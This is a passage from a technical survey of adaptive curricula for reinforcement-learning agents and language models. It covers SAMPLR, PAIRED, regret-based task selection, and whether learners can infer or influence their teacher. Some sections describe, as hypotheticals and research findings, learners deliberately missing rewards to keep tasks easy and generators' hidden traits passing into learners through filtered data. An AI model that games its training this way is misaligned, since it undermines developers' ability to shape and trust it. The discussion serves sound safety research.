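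Mixing in whole random levels would be a much less efficient remedy. If the teacher presents only apple levels and a share r of the curriculum comes from the reference distribution, the apple is correct with probability 1 − 0.3r. Always eating apples earns 3(1 − 0.3r) and always eating bananas earns 3r, so bananas become the better choice only when r exceeds 77%. This is a little better than in the two-box game, where the payoff lasts until every task is random, because always eating apples earns less than always eating bananas on the random levels.

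Even this threshold holds only if the learner can't tell which levels the teacher chose. If the teacher favors levels with many rooms, the number of rooms is a clue. A learner could then eat apples after a long route and bananas after a short one, and the random levels would correct this only where they look like the teacher's levels. Naive grounding avoids the problem because the fruit no longer depends on the route.

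### Ice on the road

Redrawing hidden parameters at random has a drawback when they affect the whole task instead of only its last step. Suppose a self-driving car must learn to handle black ice, which is invisible to it and rare on real roads. If the teacher chooses where to put the ice, the car may learn to expect the wrong amount of it. Drawing the ice at random at its natural frequency avoids this, but gives the car little practice on it.

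Jiang and colleagues built this task in a racing simulator where an icy section of track has no friction, so the car can neither accelerate nor brake. For each track they drew the frequency of ice from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, which has an average of 1/16, or about 6%. Their own method, sample-matched prioritized level replay (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the learner concludes from them. It works in five steps:

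1. The teacher replays a stored track with high estimated regret, including its ice.
2. At each moment of the drive, a second simulator copies the exact physical state of the first.
3. The second simulator redraws the ice on every section the car has not yet visited. It uses the frequency that the reference distribution implies, given the sections driven so far.
4. The learner chooses an action, and the second simulator calculates the reward and the next state.
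5. The program trains the learner on that result, which the researchers call a fictitious transition. The drive itself continues on the teacher's track.

The third step applies Bayes' rule. If the car has driven over N₊ icy and N₋ clear sections, the expected frequency of ice on the rest of the track is

$$\frac{1 + N_+}{16 + N_+ + N_-}$$

The probability that the next section is icy is 6% at the start, 11/36 (31%) after ten icy and ten clear sections, and 1/36 (3%) after 20 clear sections. The learner therefore trains in the dangerous situations that the teacher selects, but the consequences of its actions follow the reference distribution.

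The researchers trained each method for 5 million steps and tested it on longer tracks based on Formula 1 circuits. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with standard errors.

| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust prioritized level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% of sections | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
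| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Naive grounding and SAMPLR did equally well on the reference distribution. SAMPLR did clearly better on tracks with more ice, where practice in rare conditions matters most. The uncorrected teacher did worst everywhere. It gave the learner less ice than random sampling did, because estimated regret rises with the returns available on a track, and tracks without ice offer higher returns.

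SAMPLR also removes the reward for learning this habit of the teacher. If a learner drove faster because it had learned that its tracks rarely have ice, its training score would fall, because the second simulator redraws the ice before calculating the reward. The teacher still selects which situations the learner practices.

The idea comes from a problem in cooperative games that closely resembles designer modeling. Agents that train together often develop private conventions, in which an arbitrary move conveys hidden information to a partner. Off-belief learning prevents this by training each agent as if its partners had chosen their past moves by a fixed rule, such as picking at random. Jiang and colleagues describe SAMPLR as the same method with the teacher in the partner's place, since the teacher sets the hidden parameters before each task begins. The learner trains as if nobody had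 chosen those parameters for a reason. Jiang and colleagues wanted to improve the learner's decisions, not to keep it from representing the teacher, and they did not check whether it did.

SAMPLR assumes that developers can reset the simulator to any given state and that they know the reference distribution of the hidden parameters. The researchers suggest learning a model of the environment if resets are impossible, and estimating the distribution from samples if it is unknown. Their experiment used a perfect simulator and exact probabilities, so it does not show how much errors in either would matter.

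### Random where hidden, adaptive where visible

These results suggest that developers should randomize the features a learner cannot see and let the teacher adapt the visible ones. In the fruit game, they would let the teacher adapt the rooms, but they would need to redraw the fruit at random each time a level comes up. Prioritized level replay stores complete levels, so without the redraw, a level that scored highly partly because of its fruit would return with the same fruit.

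Multiple-choice questions are a simple example. The question determines the correct option, but working it out takes effort, and the researchers count a feature as hidden when reducing the uncertainty about it takes too much effort. If the teacher tends to put the correct option third, a learner that is unsure of the answer could use that pattern. Shuffling the options removes the pattern and still lets the teacher choose the questions.

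Most tasks are harder to divide this way. In a maze where the learner sees only the nearby cells, the walls and the goal are hidden at the start and become visible as it moves. Redrawing everything out of sight would leave the teacher in control of little more than the learner's immediate surroundings. SAMPLR handles this better than naive grounding because it redraws only what the learner still doesn't know at each moment. But it would need a way to fill in the rest of a half-explored maze with the right probabilities, which is much harder than redrawing ice on separate sections of road.

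Redrawing hidden features can also lead a teacher that selects for learnability to choose tasks where practice doesn't help. An even-handed learner finds the prize in an opaque box half the time, which gives the task the highest possible learnability, 0.25, although practice cannot improve its score. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit their method to deterministic tasks that the learner either solves or fails. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate on chance-based tasks can stay near one half indefinitely, so a teacher would keep choosing them. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, since on such tasks it would stay the same.

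### What random tasks cost in simulated worlds

Mixing in random tasks hurts training only if the teacher's own choices are better than random, and Rutherford and colleagues found that many teachers' choices barely are. They studied a simulated robot that navigates to a goal using laser range readings. They compared domain randomization with two other methods, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, which also makes small changes to high-scoring tasks. Both methods select tasks by estimated regret, but the estimates tracked the learner's success rate more closely than its regret.

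As a result, the learner had already mastered much of what the teachers selected. It succeeded in about 85% of its attempts at tasks stored by prioritized level replay, and in 94% to 97% of its attempts at those stored by ACCEL. The stored tasks had an average learnability of 0.01 or 0.02, compared with 0.01 for random tasks, so replacing some of them with random ones would probably have done little harm. Sampling for learnability selected tasks with an average learnability of 0.22, so each random task in its curriculum displaces a much more useful one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* also reports that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging tasks, and that the problem gets worse in larger environments.

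The effect on the final policies depended on how Rutherford and colleagues measured it. With a single robot, all methods had similar average success rates on 10,000 random solvable tasks. When each learner was retested on the tasks where it had done worst, sampling for learnability did clearly better than domain randomization and the regret-based methods. Training on random tasks may therefore reduce average performance on the reference distribution only a little, but reduce reliability in the hardest cases more. With four robots, sampling for learnability beat domain randomization, but the regret-based methods did not.

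They also varied the random share directly. In robot navigation, fewer random tasks gave better results. In mazes, a curriculum with half its tasks random did slightly better than one with none. These comparisons used only three training runs each, but they suggest that in an easy environment, random tasks can be added without worsening results, and can even improve them.

One compromise, tested in a related experiment, is for the teacher to choose with equal probability among all tasks that the learner sometimes solves and sometimes fails, instead of ranking them by learnability. In two of the environments, this performed worse than ranking but better than the regret-based methods. The learner's record affects only which tasks are eligible, so the learner would have less to gain from predicting how the teacher reacts. It could still exploit any bias in which tasks are eligible.

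Adaptive teaching can also lengthen training. On one graphics processor, training a single robot took 42 minutes with domain randomization, 46 with sampling for learnability and 84 with robust prioritized level replay, which spends half its attempts on scoring. With four robots, sampling for learnability took 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) describes a further difficulty when the teacher is itself a trained network. Its teacher gets one piece of experience each time the learner completes a whole period of training, so the method generates artificial records of learners to supplement the real ones.

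Whether random tasks slow learning depends on whether one counts simulator steps or weight updates. In the icy-road experiment, SAMPLR overtook domain randomization much earlier in training when Jiang and colleagues counted updates. SAMPLR made half as many updates for the same number of steps, because it used half its episodes only to score new tracks. Developers with a fast simulator and compute-heavy updates therefore gain more from an adaptive teacher than those with a slow simulator.

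The range of tasks the teacher can choose from matters too. In the Craftax experiments of Mitsides and colleagues, the strongest baseline was a learner with no curriculum, which played a new random world in every episode. Its mean return was 41.6, at least as high as those of prioritized level replay and sampling for learnability. Those two methods could only choose among random seeds, which determine the terrain layout but not which skills the learner needs. The method that rewrites the game's code reached 48.6, even though it spent a fifth of its training in the unmodified game. Its learners defeated one kind of late-game enemy in 15% of episodes, compared with 0% for every other method.

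With a purely random curriculum, the learner would thus have done no worse than with a teacher that only rearranges terrain, but it would never have learned some of the skills it gained from a teacher that can restructure the game. Jiang expects random sampling to fall further behind as the number of possible tasks grows, because a randomly drawn task becomes less likely to be useful for learning. Random sampling can also fail because its range is too wide, as it did with the Half-Cheetah robot.

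### What random problems cost a language model

For language models, the way they learn from a problem gives a first estimate of the price. A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With G independent answers and a success rate p, the probability of a useful group is

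$$1 - p^G - (1 - p)^G$$

The chance that eight answers include both a right and a wrong one is 99% when the model solves the problem half the time, 34% when it solves it 95% of the time, and 8% at 99%. Most of the effort spent on problems the model almost always solves or almost always fails is therefore wasted.

*SwS* (2025) generates new mathematics problems around a model's weaknesses and keeps those the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. Across four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, nearly 35% of the generated problems fell in this range. If only these were useful, training on a uniform sample would take about 2.9 problems for each useful one. The next table combines this figure with the payoff in the two-box game. Its two columns describe different tasks, so it only illustrates the shape of the trade-off.

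| Random share of the curriculum | Payoff in the two-box game | Training problems per useful problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.9 |

As random problems replace more of a curriculum, the number of training problems needed rises slowly at first and then faster, while the payoff falls steadily. Replacing the first fifth requires about 15% more training problems, and replacing the last fifth requires about 37% more. These estimates are probably too high, since a problem that the model solves 80% of the time still produces a useful group of eight attempts in 83% of cases. They also don't measure how much longer a model with a random curriculum would need to reach the same score.

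Selecting problems by difficulty may save less computation than the table suggests, because the model must first attempt the problems to measure their difficulty. If 35% of candidates are suitable, the model must try about 286 to collect 100. If it answers each candidate as often as it would in training, selection reduces the number of weight updates but not the number of answers. Scoring added little time for the mazes of Rutherford and colleagues, taking 2.2 seconds per round compared with 35 seconds for training. Language models produce answers slowly, so scoring takes up a larger share of the time.

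Reusing old results reduces the computation needed to select problems by difficulty. *DARE* (2026) uses importance sampling, which reweights earlier results to estimate how hard each problem is for the current model. It then draws problems of varied difficulty instead of only those closest to a target. It reports fewer training steps and less running time than other methods that select by difficulty, so its results don't measure how many extra steps or how much extra time uniform sampling would take.

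Old or scarce results also make a teacher less accurate. *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two problems that a model had answered correctly in every attempt of its latest round. In 32 further attempts, the model solved one every time and the other only 69% of the time. A teacher that relied on the latest round would treat the two alike. The paper's method uses a problem's whole history, which gives a more reliable estimate and also makes the choice of problems depend on more of the learner's past record.

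Uniform sampling doesn't remove biases that problems share because of a common origin. In *SwS*, a single Llama model wrote all the synthetic problems, with the same instructions about difficulty, and based them on topics where the learner had done badly. Drawing from this set at random would stop the curriculum from reacting to the learner's latest results, but the problems would still reflect its earlier weaknesses and patterns in how the Llama model writes problems.

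## Can the statistics of a curriculum be hidden from the learner?

Hiding how often each kind of task appears barely delays a learner, because it can estimate the frequencies from the tasks it sees. Suppose the generator in the two-box game puts the prize in the left box 90% of the time, without telling the learner. After ten tasks, there is a 99.8% chance that the prize has been on the left more often than on the right. The learner can open whichever box has held the prize more often so far, and guess when the counts are equal. On average, it then misses only about 0.6 more prizes than a learner that knew the percentage from the start, however long the run lasts. Almost two thirds of that loss comes from the first task.

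Hiding a curriculum's statistics therefore requires limiting what the learner can carry from one task to the next. The learner can get information about the source through cues inside a task, memory kept between tasks, updates to its weights, and its own effect on later tasks.

### Hidden incentives and absent ones

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between whether an incentive is present and whether it is revealed to the learner, which matters for every form of concealment. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. A present incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training experience, and revealed otherwise. For example, a learner would score higher on a test set by fitting its predictions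 to the test answers, but this incentive stays hidden because developers keep those answers out of training.

The payoff from modeling the source measures whether an incentive is present. A fair coin removes the incentive in the two-box game. Clearing the learner's memory between tasks hides the incentive to identify the generator but leaves it in place. A hidden incentive can reappear when developers change the training method, even if they keep the tasks and rewards the same.

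### Labels and cues inside a task

The simplest step is to strip metadata, such as the generator's name, the file path, the difficulty rating and the task's number in the sequence. The task's text may still be enough to identify the generator, even after paraphrasing, as it was for Sun and colleagues' classifier. Removing the metadata also gives the learner more reason to look for cues in the text.

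Developers could go further by filtering out every task that shows a particular trait of the generator. Experiments on phantom transfer by Draganov and colleagues (2026) show how hard this is. A language model is told to favor something, such as the United Kingdom, and then answers ordinary requests. (The literature calls this model a teacher, but it does not react to the learner, so here it counts as a fixed generator.) Fixed rules and a second model, told what to look for, remove every answer that refers to the favored thing. A learner trained on the remaining answers still comes to favor it.

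Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for what the filters had missed. They turned each answer into a vector, subtracted the vectors of answers from an unbiased model, and compared the result with a long list of candidate topics. This simple method identified the topic of the bias with a correlation of 0.83 when they knew which model had written the answers, and 0.46 when they did not. They found that different models seem to express the same bias through different vocabulary, so a filter that works for one generator may fail for another.

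These traces are still ordinary cues. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models can often detect the preference by reading the filtered data. Better filters might therefore remove more of it. But a preference for one country is a single, known trait, whereas developers who wanted to remove every sign of how they choose tasks would first have to list their own habits.

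### Memory kept between tasks

Developers can clear the learner's memory after every task to close this channel. If the learner needs to keep its memory across tasks, developers can instead switch generators at irregular times without announcing it.

Switching tasks without announcing it does little to hide a curriculum's statistics from the learner. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network, including transformers, to predict sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence was made of segments with their own randomly drawn probability of a one, and nothing marked where a segment ended. The researchers chose schedules of switches for which they could calculate the optimal predictions, and tested the networks on 10,000 sequences of 256 symbols. The best networks of almost every kind came close to the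 optimum.

When all segments had the same length, the networks learned that length and predicted the switches perfectly, doing as well as a predictor that was given the switching times. Developers who change generators every hundred tasks therefore make the changes predictable to the learner. The networks also learned the statistics of irregular schedules. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on a schedule they had not trained on, their performance suffered much as it did for exact algorithms that still assumed the training schedule.

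A calculation for the two-box game shows how short the delay is. Suppose the source switches between the two opposed generators with probability 0.1 before each task, and the learner is currently certain that it faces the left-favoring one. If the next prize is on the right, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{switched}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

If the prize after that is also on the right, the probability that the right-favoring generator is now in use rises to 0.9. Two tasks are enough to detect most changes.

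Clearing the memory is more effective. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model without memory, however large, cannot in general learn these predictions, because the correct prediction depends on earlier observations. Their definition of a memoryless model lets its predictions depend on the position in the sequence, so a learner that sees a task counter could still learn a fixed timetable. This is a reason to strip the counter along with the other metadata. Developers also have to clear anything outside the network that persists between tasks, such as notes or files an agent left in its working directory.

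The experiments covered only binary sequences and four kinds of schedule. Genewein and colleagues expect the results to extend to richer data but call this speculative. They note that task switches are often easier to detect in such data, since a single frame of a video game can be enough to identify the game. Clearing a learner's memory after every task also has a drawback, because the learner gets no practice in adapting over a long project or conversation, a skill developers may want it to have.

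### Weight updates

A learner with no memory between tasks still changes with each weight update, and updates can accumulate evidence that no single task contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with a setup close to the two-box game. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips, without stating how biased the coins were, and then asked the models about the bias. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips with 90% confidence, so the models had to combine many separate examples.

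Models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave higher probability to 80% than models trained on the other coin, although their answers were not accurate in absolute terms. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was shown up to 200 training examples in its input instead of being trained on them. Clearing the context would therefore not have removed what the trained models learned.

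Another experiment resembles a population of generators. Each training example showed three inputs and outputs of one function, chosen at random from a pair such as "subtract one" and "multiply by three". The examples did not name the functions or mention that there were two. The fine-tuned models reproduced the mixture almost perfectly. When the researchers asked which functions the examples had used, the models did better than the baseline but poorly overall. The paper calls the ability unreliable and says it was unlikely to matter for safety in the models of that time. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so the ability may grow with scale.

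#### Shuffling the order

The weights can also preserve the order of the curriculum. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about famous people, renamed with random strings so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. The researchers then asked the model about each name and recorded its internal activations. The average activations for the six sets lay on a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last about 90% of the time, including names the classifier had not been trained on.

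A set's position on this line also depended on how much the model had trained on it. Fifteen passes moved a set further toward the recent end than five did. Training on an old set again also moved it to the recent end. The activations therefore contain information about when a topic appeared in the curriculum and how much weight the developers gave it, both of which curriculum hiding is supposed to conceal.

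Shuffling works if it starts early enough. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all six sets from the beginning, the classifier did no better than guessing. When they shuffled only after training in sequence, the traces faded, but after 30 further passes through the mixed data the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Traces of individual questions were weaker than traces of whole topics, and disappeared after mixing.

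Shuffling the curriculum in advance does little for an adaptive teacher, because most of the curriculum doesn't exist before training begins. Developers can still shuffle tasks within a batch or delay a task by a few updates, but phases such as "short mazes first, long mazes later" remain. Removing these phases would also remove the progression from easy to hard.

A learner does not necessarily use a trace that is present in its activations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model to report the training stage at which a name had appeared, and it was right for about 80% of names not used in this fine-tuning. They do not claim that models use this information without such fine-tuning, but they suggest that a model might learn to use it if that helped to reduce the training loss. All their models had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the data were artificial.

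#### Traits that pass through filtered data

Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a generator's traits can reach a learner even through data that seems unrelated to them. They instructed a model to love owls, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format. They then trained a second copy of the same base model, which had not been given the instruction, on the remaining lists. After training, the second copy often named the owl as its favorite animal.

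Cloud and colleagues concluded that this kind of transfer through numbers requires the generator and the learner to share a base model. The current evidence supports a weaker claim. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models and concluded that the effect is strongest when the base model is the same. Phantom transfer crosses between models more easily, which researchers have attributed to faint meaningful traces in its text.

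Later studies disagreed about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only when they trained a low-rank adapter, which can change the model in only a limited number of directions, and vanished when they updated all the model's weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the prompt-based method produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models and failed for complex beliefs, such as the belief that AI is superior to humans.

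Feng and colleagues reproduced the failure under full training, but only for small datasets. With 25,800 number lists from a model with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned learner named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, while a learner with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both learners acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect as adding new ones. More unique tasks from the same generator made the transfer stronger, which is evidence against using more varied tasks to dilute a generator's traits.

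Nief and colleagues' results also matter for testing. They trained a learner on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, using the same system prompt (the standing instruction before each conversation) throughout. The learner named the wolf in about 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. An audit could therefore miss a trait if it doesn't reproduce the training setting.

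Selecting tasks can pass on a preference too, even if the person or program that selects them writes nothing. Feng and colleagues tested this with a method called logit-linear selection, which takes pairs of answers from an existing dataset. Each pair has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻ to some request p. The method adds an instruction s, such as "You really love owls", and measures how far it shifts a model π toward the preferred answer:

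$$w = \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

If the preferred answer is normally twice as likely as the rejected one, and three times as likely with the instruction, then w = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The learner trained only on pairs with a high w and, with suitable training settings, came to write about owls more often in its stories. A curriculum is also a selection from a larger set of tasks, so its selection criterion could affect the learner in a similar way. However, the pairs in this experiment were chosen specifically to carry the preference, while an ordinary teacher chooses tasks for difficulty or regret.

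These results show something closer to prior fitting than to designer modeling. A learner that acquires a love of owls has absorbed a trait of its generator, but there is no sign that it represents a generator that loves owls. The results still complicate the choice of generators. Closely related generators are harder to tell apart, but one that shares the learner's base model is also the most likely to pass on its traits. Systems in which one model writes the problems and a copy of it solves them have this weakness.

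### The learner's effect on later tasks

Hiding how a teacher reacts to the learner would mean preventing the learner from benefiting from that reaction. The usual approach is to make the learner short-sighted by rewarding each action only for its effect on the current task. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this hides the incentive to affect later tasks. They used two "unit tests", problems simple enough that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

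In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be zero at the next step, and so easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lowers it at the next step by the other number's variance. A learner that makes such predictions fails the test.

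The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 0.5 and lowers it at the next step by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The developers in this example want a short-sighted learner, so a learner passes if it defects.

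Learners passed both tests under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed. The rewards and the basic learning rule had not changed, so the incentive was already present and the selection step revealed it.

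Selection can do this in two ways. It can use results from several steps, which favors learners that give something up now for a later gain. It can also pick up a correlation between a learner's current move and its previous one, even when it uses results from only one step. For example, suppose five learners cooperate and earn 0 each, and one of them switches to defection. That learner earns 0.5 once, and the program copies it. At the next step, it faces its own earlier defection and earns −0.5, which puts it last.

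A population isn't always necessary. When Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the learner cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its records of cooperation came right after earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was. These failures required an artificial starting memory, and the learner always defected without one.

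#### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. In the Q-learning experiment, no learner with context swapping went on to cooperate most of the time.

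In one exception, with ten learners and replacement after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain why. Copying may leave a small population full of near-identical learners, so that a cooperator often inherits the environment of another cooperator.

The same remedy could apply to the glass boxes. Suppose ten learners rotate among ten task sequences after every block, and each sequence has its own teacher. A learner that deliberately misses a visible prize loses a point, and a different learner receives the next easy block. Selection between the ten would then favor learners that take every prize. But if all ten are copies of one model and developers compare whole training runs, the learner that gets the easy block has the same weights as the one that lost the point. Rotation would then not stop selection from favoring a run whose copies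 keep the boxes easy.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and changed how often they returned. With population-based training, the system predicted clicks more accurately, but the audience and its interests also shifted faster. Context swapping had no significant effect on that shift, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues believe it does not suit this problem, because the copies of the service diverge until the best behavior differs between them.

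Adaptive curricula diverge in the same way. A teacher adapted to one learner's weaknesses will give the next learner unsuitable tasks, so frequent rotation loses much of the benefit of adapting. Developers may also add a selection step without thinking of it as part of the curriculum. For example, PopuLoRA regularly replaces its weakest members, which could in principle reveal an incentive to influence tasks. Changing the tasks so that the gain disappears avoids this risk for the features it covers. SAMPLR does this for hidden features with its fictitious transitions.

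### What a learner loses by not knowing its examples were chosen

Successful concealment has a cost of its own, because the way somebody chose an example is often evidence about what it is an example of. Suppose a maze has 100 cells, and the learner considers two possibilities: goals can be in any cell, or only in the ten cells of the top row. It sees three mazes, all with goals in the top row. If it knows that a program drew each goal at random from the permitted cells, the probability of three particular goals is 1/|h|³, where |h| is the number of permitted cells. The evidence then favors the smaller set by

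$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/100)^3} = 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) call this the size principle in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*. It depends on the learner knowing how the examples were chosen. If somebody may have picked these mazes for a reason unrelated to the permitted cells, the learner knows only that each goal is in a permitted cell, which is true under both possibilities and so favors neither. To rule out the larger set, the learner would need another kind of information, such as a statement that goals never appear in the lower rows.

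A learner can infer even more if it knows that the examples come from someone who wants it to understand. *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who favors examples that lead the learner to the right conclusion, and a learner who takes this into account. A helpful teacher whose goals could be anywhere would probably show one outside the top row, since that rules out the smaller set. A single goal in the top row is therefore strong evidence for the smaller set. If both sets start out equally likely and the teacher picks each example in proportion to how strongly it supports the right answer, one maze with its goal in the top row favors the smaller set by 100 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for a random draw. If the teacher also anticipates this reasoning, the ratio rises to about 910 to 1.

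Most automated teachers are not helpful in this sense. A teacher that selects tasks for high regret may send three mazes with goals in the top row because the learner keeps failing there. A learner that treats these mazes as a random sample will put odds of 1,000 to 1 on goals appearing only in the top row. With access to the teacher's rule, it could discount the evidence. Hiding the rule can therefore lead to wrong conclusions as well as slower learning. No experiment appears to have measured either effect by training the same learner on one curriculum with and without an account of how the tasks were chosen.

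Developers could limit the loss by disclosing the sampling rule but not its purpose. In the maze example, a learner can reach odds of 1,000 to 1 using only the fact that the goals are random draws from the permitted cells. To draw the stronger conclusion from a single maze, it must represent a teacher who wants it to succeed, which is designer modeling.

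## Does it help to use the teacher only during training?

Switching a teacher off after training does not lower the payoff from modeling it, because the learner earns that payoff on the training tasks. The argument for a training-only teacher has three steps:

1. After training, no teacher chooses the learner's tasks.
2. A model of the teacher is therefore of no further use to the learner.
3. The learner will therefore not have such a model.

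Removing the teacher after training does not prevent the learner from modeling it during training. Training strengthens whatever raises the score at the time, and the teacher's later absence has no effect on those scores. Once developers freeze the weights, nothing removes what the learner has absorbed. Developers can make sure that no teacher remains after training, which makes a model of the teacher mostly useless from then on, but a model of the designer might still be useful because the same person may later audit the system.

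Suppose the generator in the two-box game puts the prize on the left 90% of the time, but in the reference distribution it is there only 30% of the time. A learner that always opens the left box scores 0.9 in training. Like the robot that leans into an absent wind, it then does badly in use, scoring 0.3 when always opening the right box would score 0.7.

Behavior that influenced the source during training can persist in the same way. A learner that misses one visible prize in ten to stay with the glass boxes may keep missing it when no teacher is there to respond. Source identification adapts better. A learner trained with two opposed generators would soon identify the new source as the right-favoring one and score close to 0.7.

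### Choosing tasks and demonstrating solutions

Some researchers use "teacher" to mean a system that demonstrates solutions using information the learner lacks. Removing such a demonstrator doesn't change the task source. Suppose a demonstrator can see into the opaque boxes and always opens the one with the prize. A learner that imitates it without seeing inside can only match how often it opens each box, so the learner opens the left box 90% of the time. It scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in training and 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 on the reference distribution. Removing the demonstrator doesn't remove this habit, because it comes from how the generator placed the prizes.

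### How PAIRED trains a learner to do without its teacher

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, uses a task-choosing teacher that is absent from the final tests. It trains three networks: the teacher, the learner (which they call the protagonist) and a second learner, the antagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The teacher builds a maze by placing the starting point, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time. It sees the whole maze and receives a random input that lets it vary its designs.
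2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. It trains the protagonist to lower this number, and the teacher and the antagonist to raise it.

Shorter routes earn more, so the teacher gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to build harder mazes. However, the regret estimate is biased because it compares a best score with an average. Two equally good learners that each succeed half the time would still produce a positive regret.

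PAIRED's learners solved 40% and 18% of their trials in maze tests that involved no teacher, while learners trained against a score-minimizing teacher solved 10% and 0%. PAIRED's learners therefore kept their skills without the teacher, as Dennis and colleagues intended. But their weights also hold any habits they picked up from the teacher, and success rates alone do not reveal those habits.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, describe two ways PAIRED fails. First, the teacher has to set more than 169 parameters in a maze before it gets any feedback, and its designs often collapse into a narrow range. Second, the protagonist can fall permanently behind the antagonist. In a car-racing environment, the teacher settled on simple tracks that the antagonist drove well and the protagonist did not. After 5 million steps,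 the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks.

They tried two main fixes. An entropy bonus rewards the networks for keeping their choices varied. Cloning also trains the protagonist to copy the antagonist, which acts as a demonstrator with no extra information. The table gives success rates on unfamiliar mazes after training on mazes with 25 blocks.

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze | Average of 12 mazes |
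|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 27% | 0% | 24% |
| With entropy bonus | 28% | 11% | 45% |
| With cloning | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| With both | 77% | 26% | 59% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 66% | 40% | 64% |

Cloning helped only when combined with the entropy bonus. On mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus alone worked best, and Mediratta and colleagues warn that cloning can make a learner less robust if it was not falling behind. A teacher that is stuck on a few designs is also easy to model, so the bonus may reduce how much a learner gains from modeling it, but the experiments measured only skill and did not test this.

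### A habit that outlived its source

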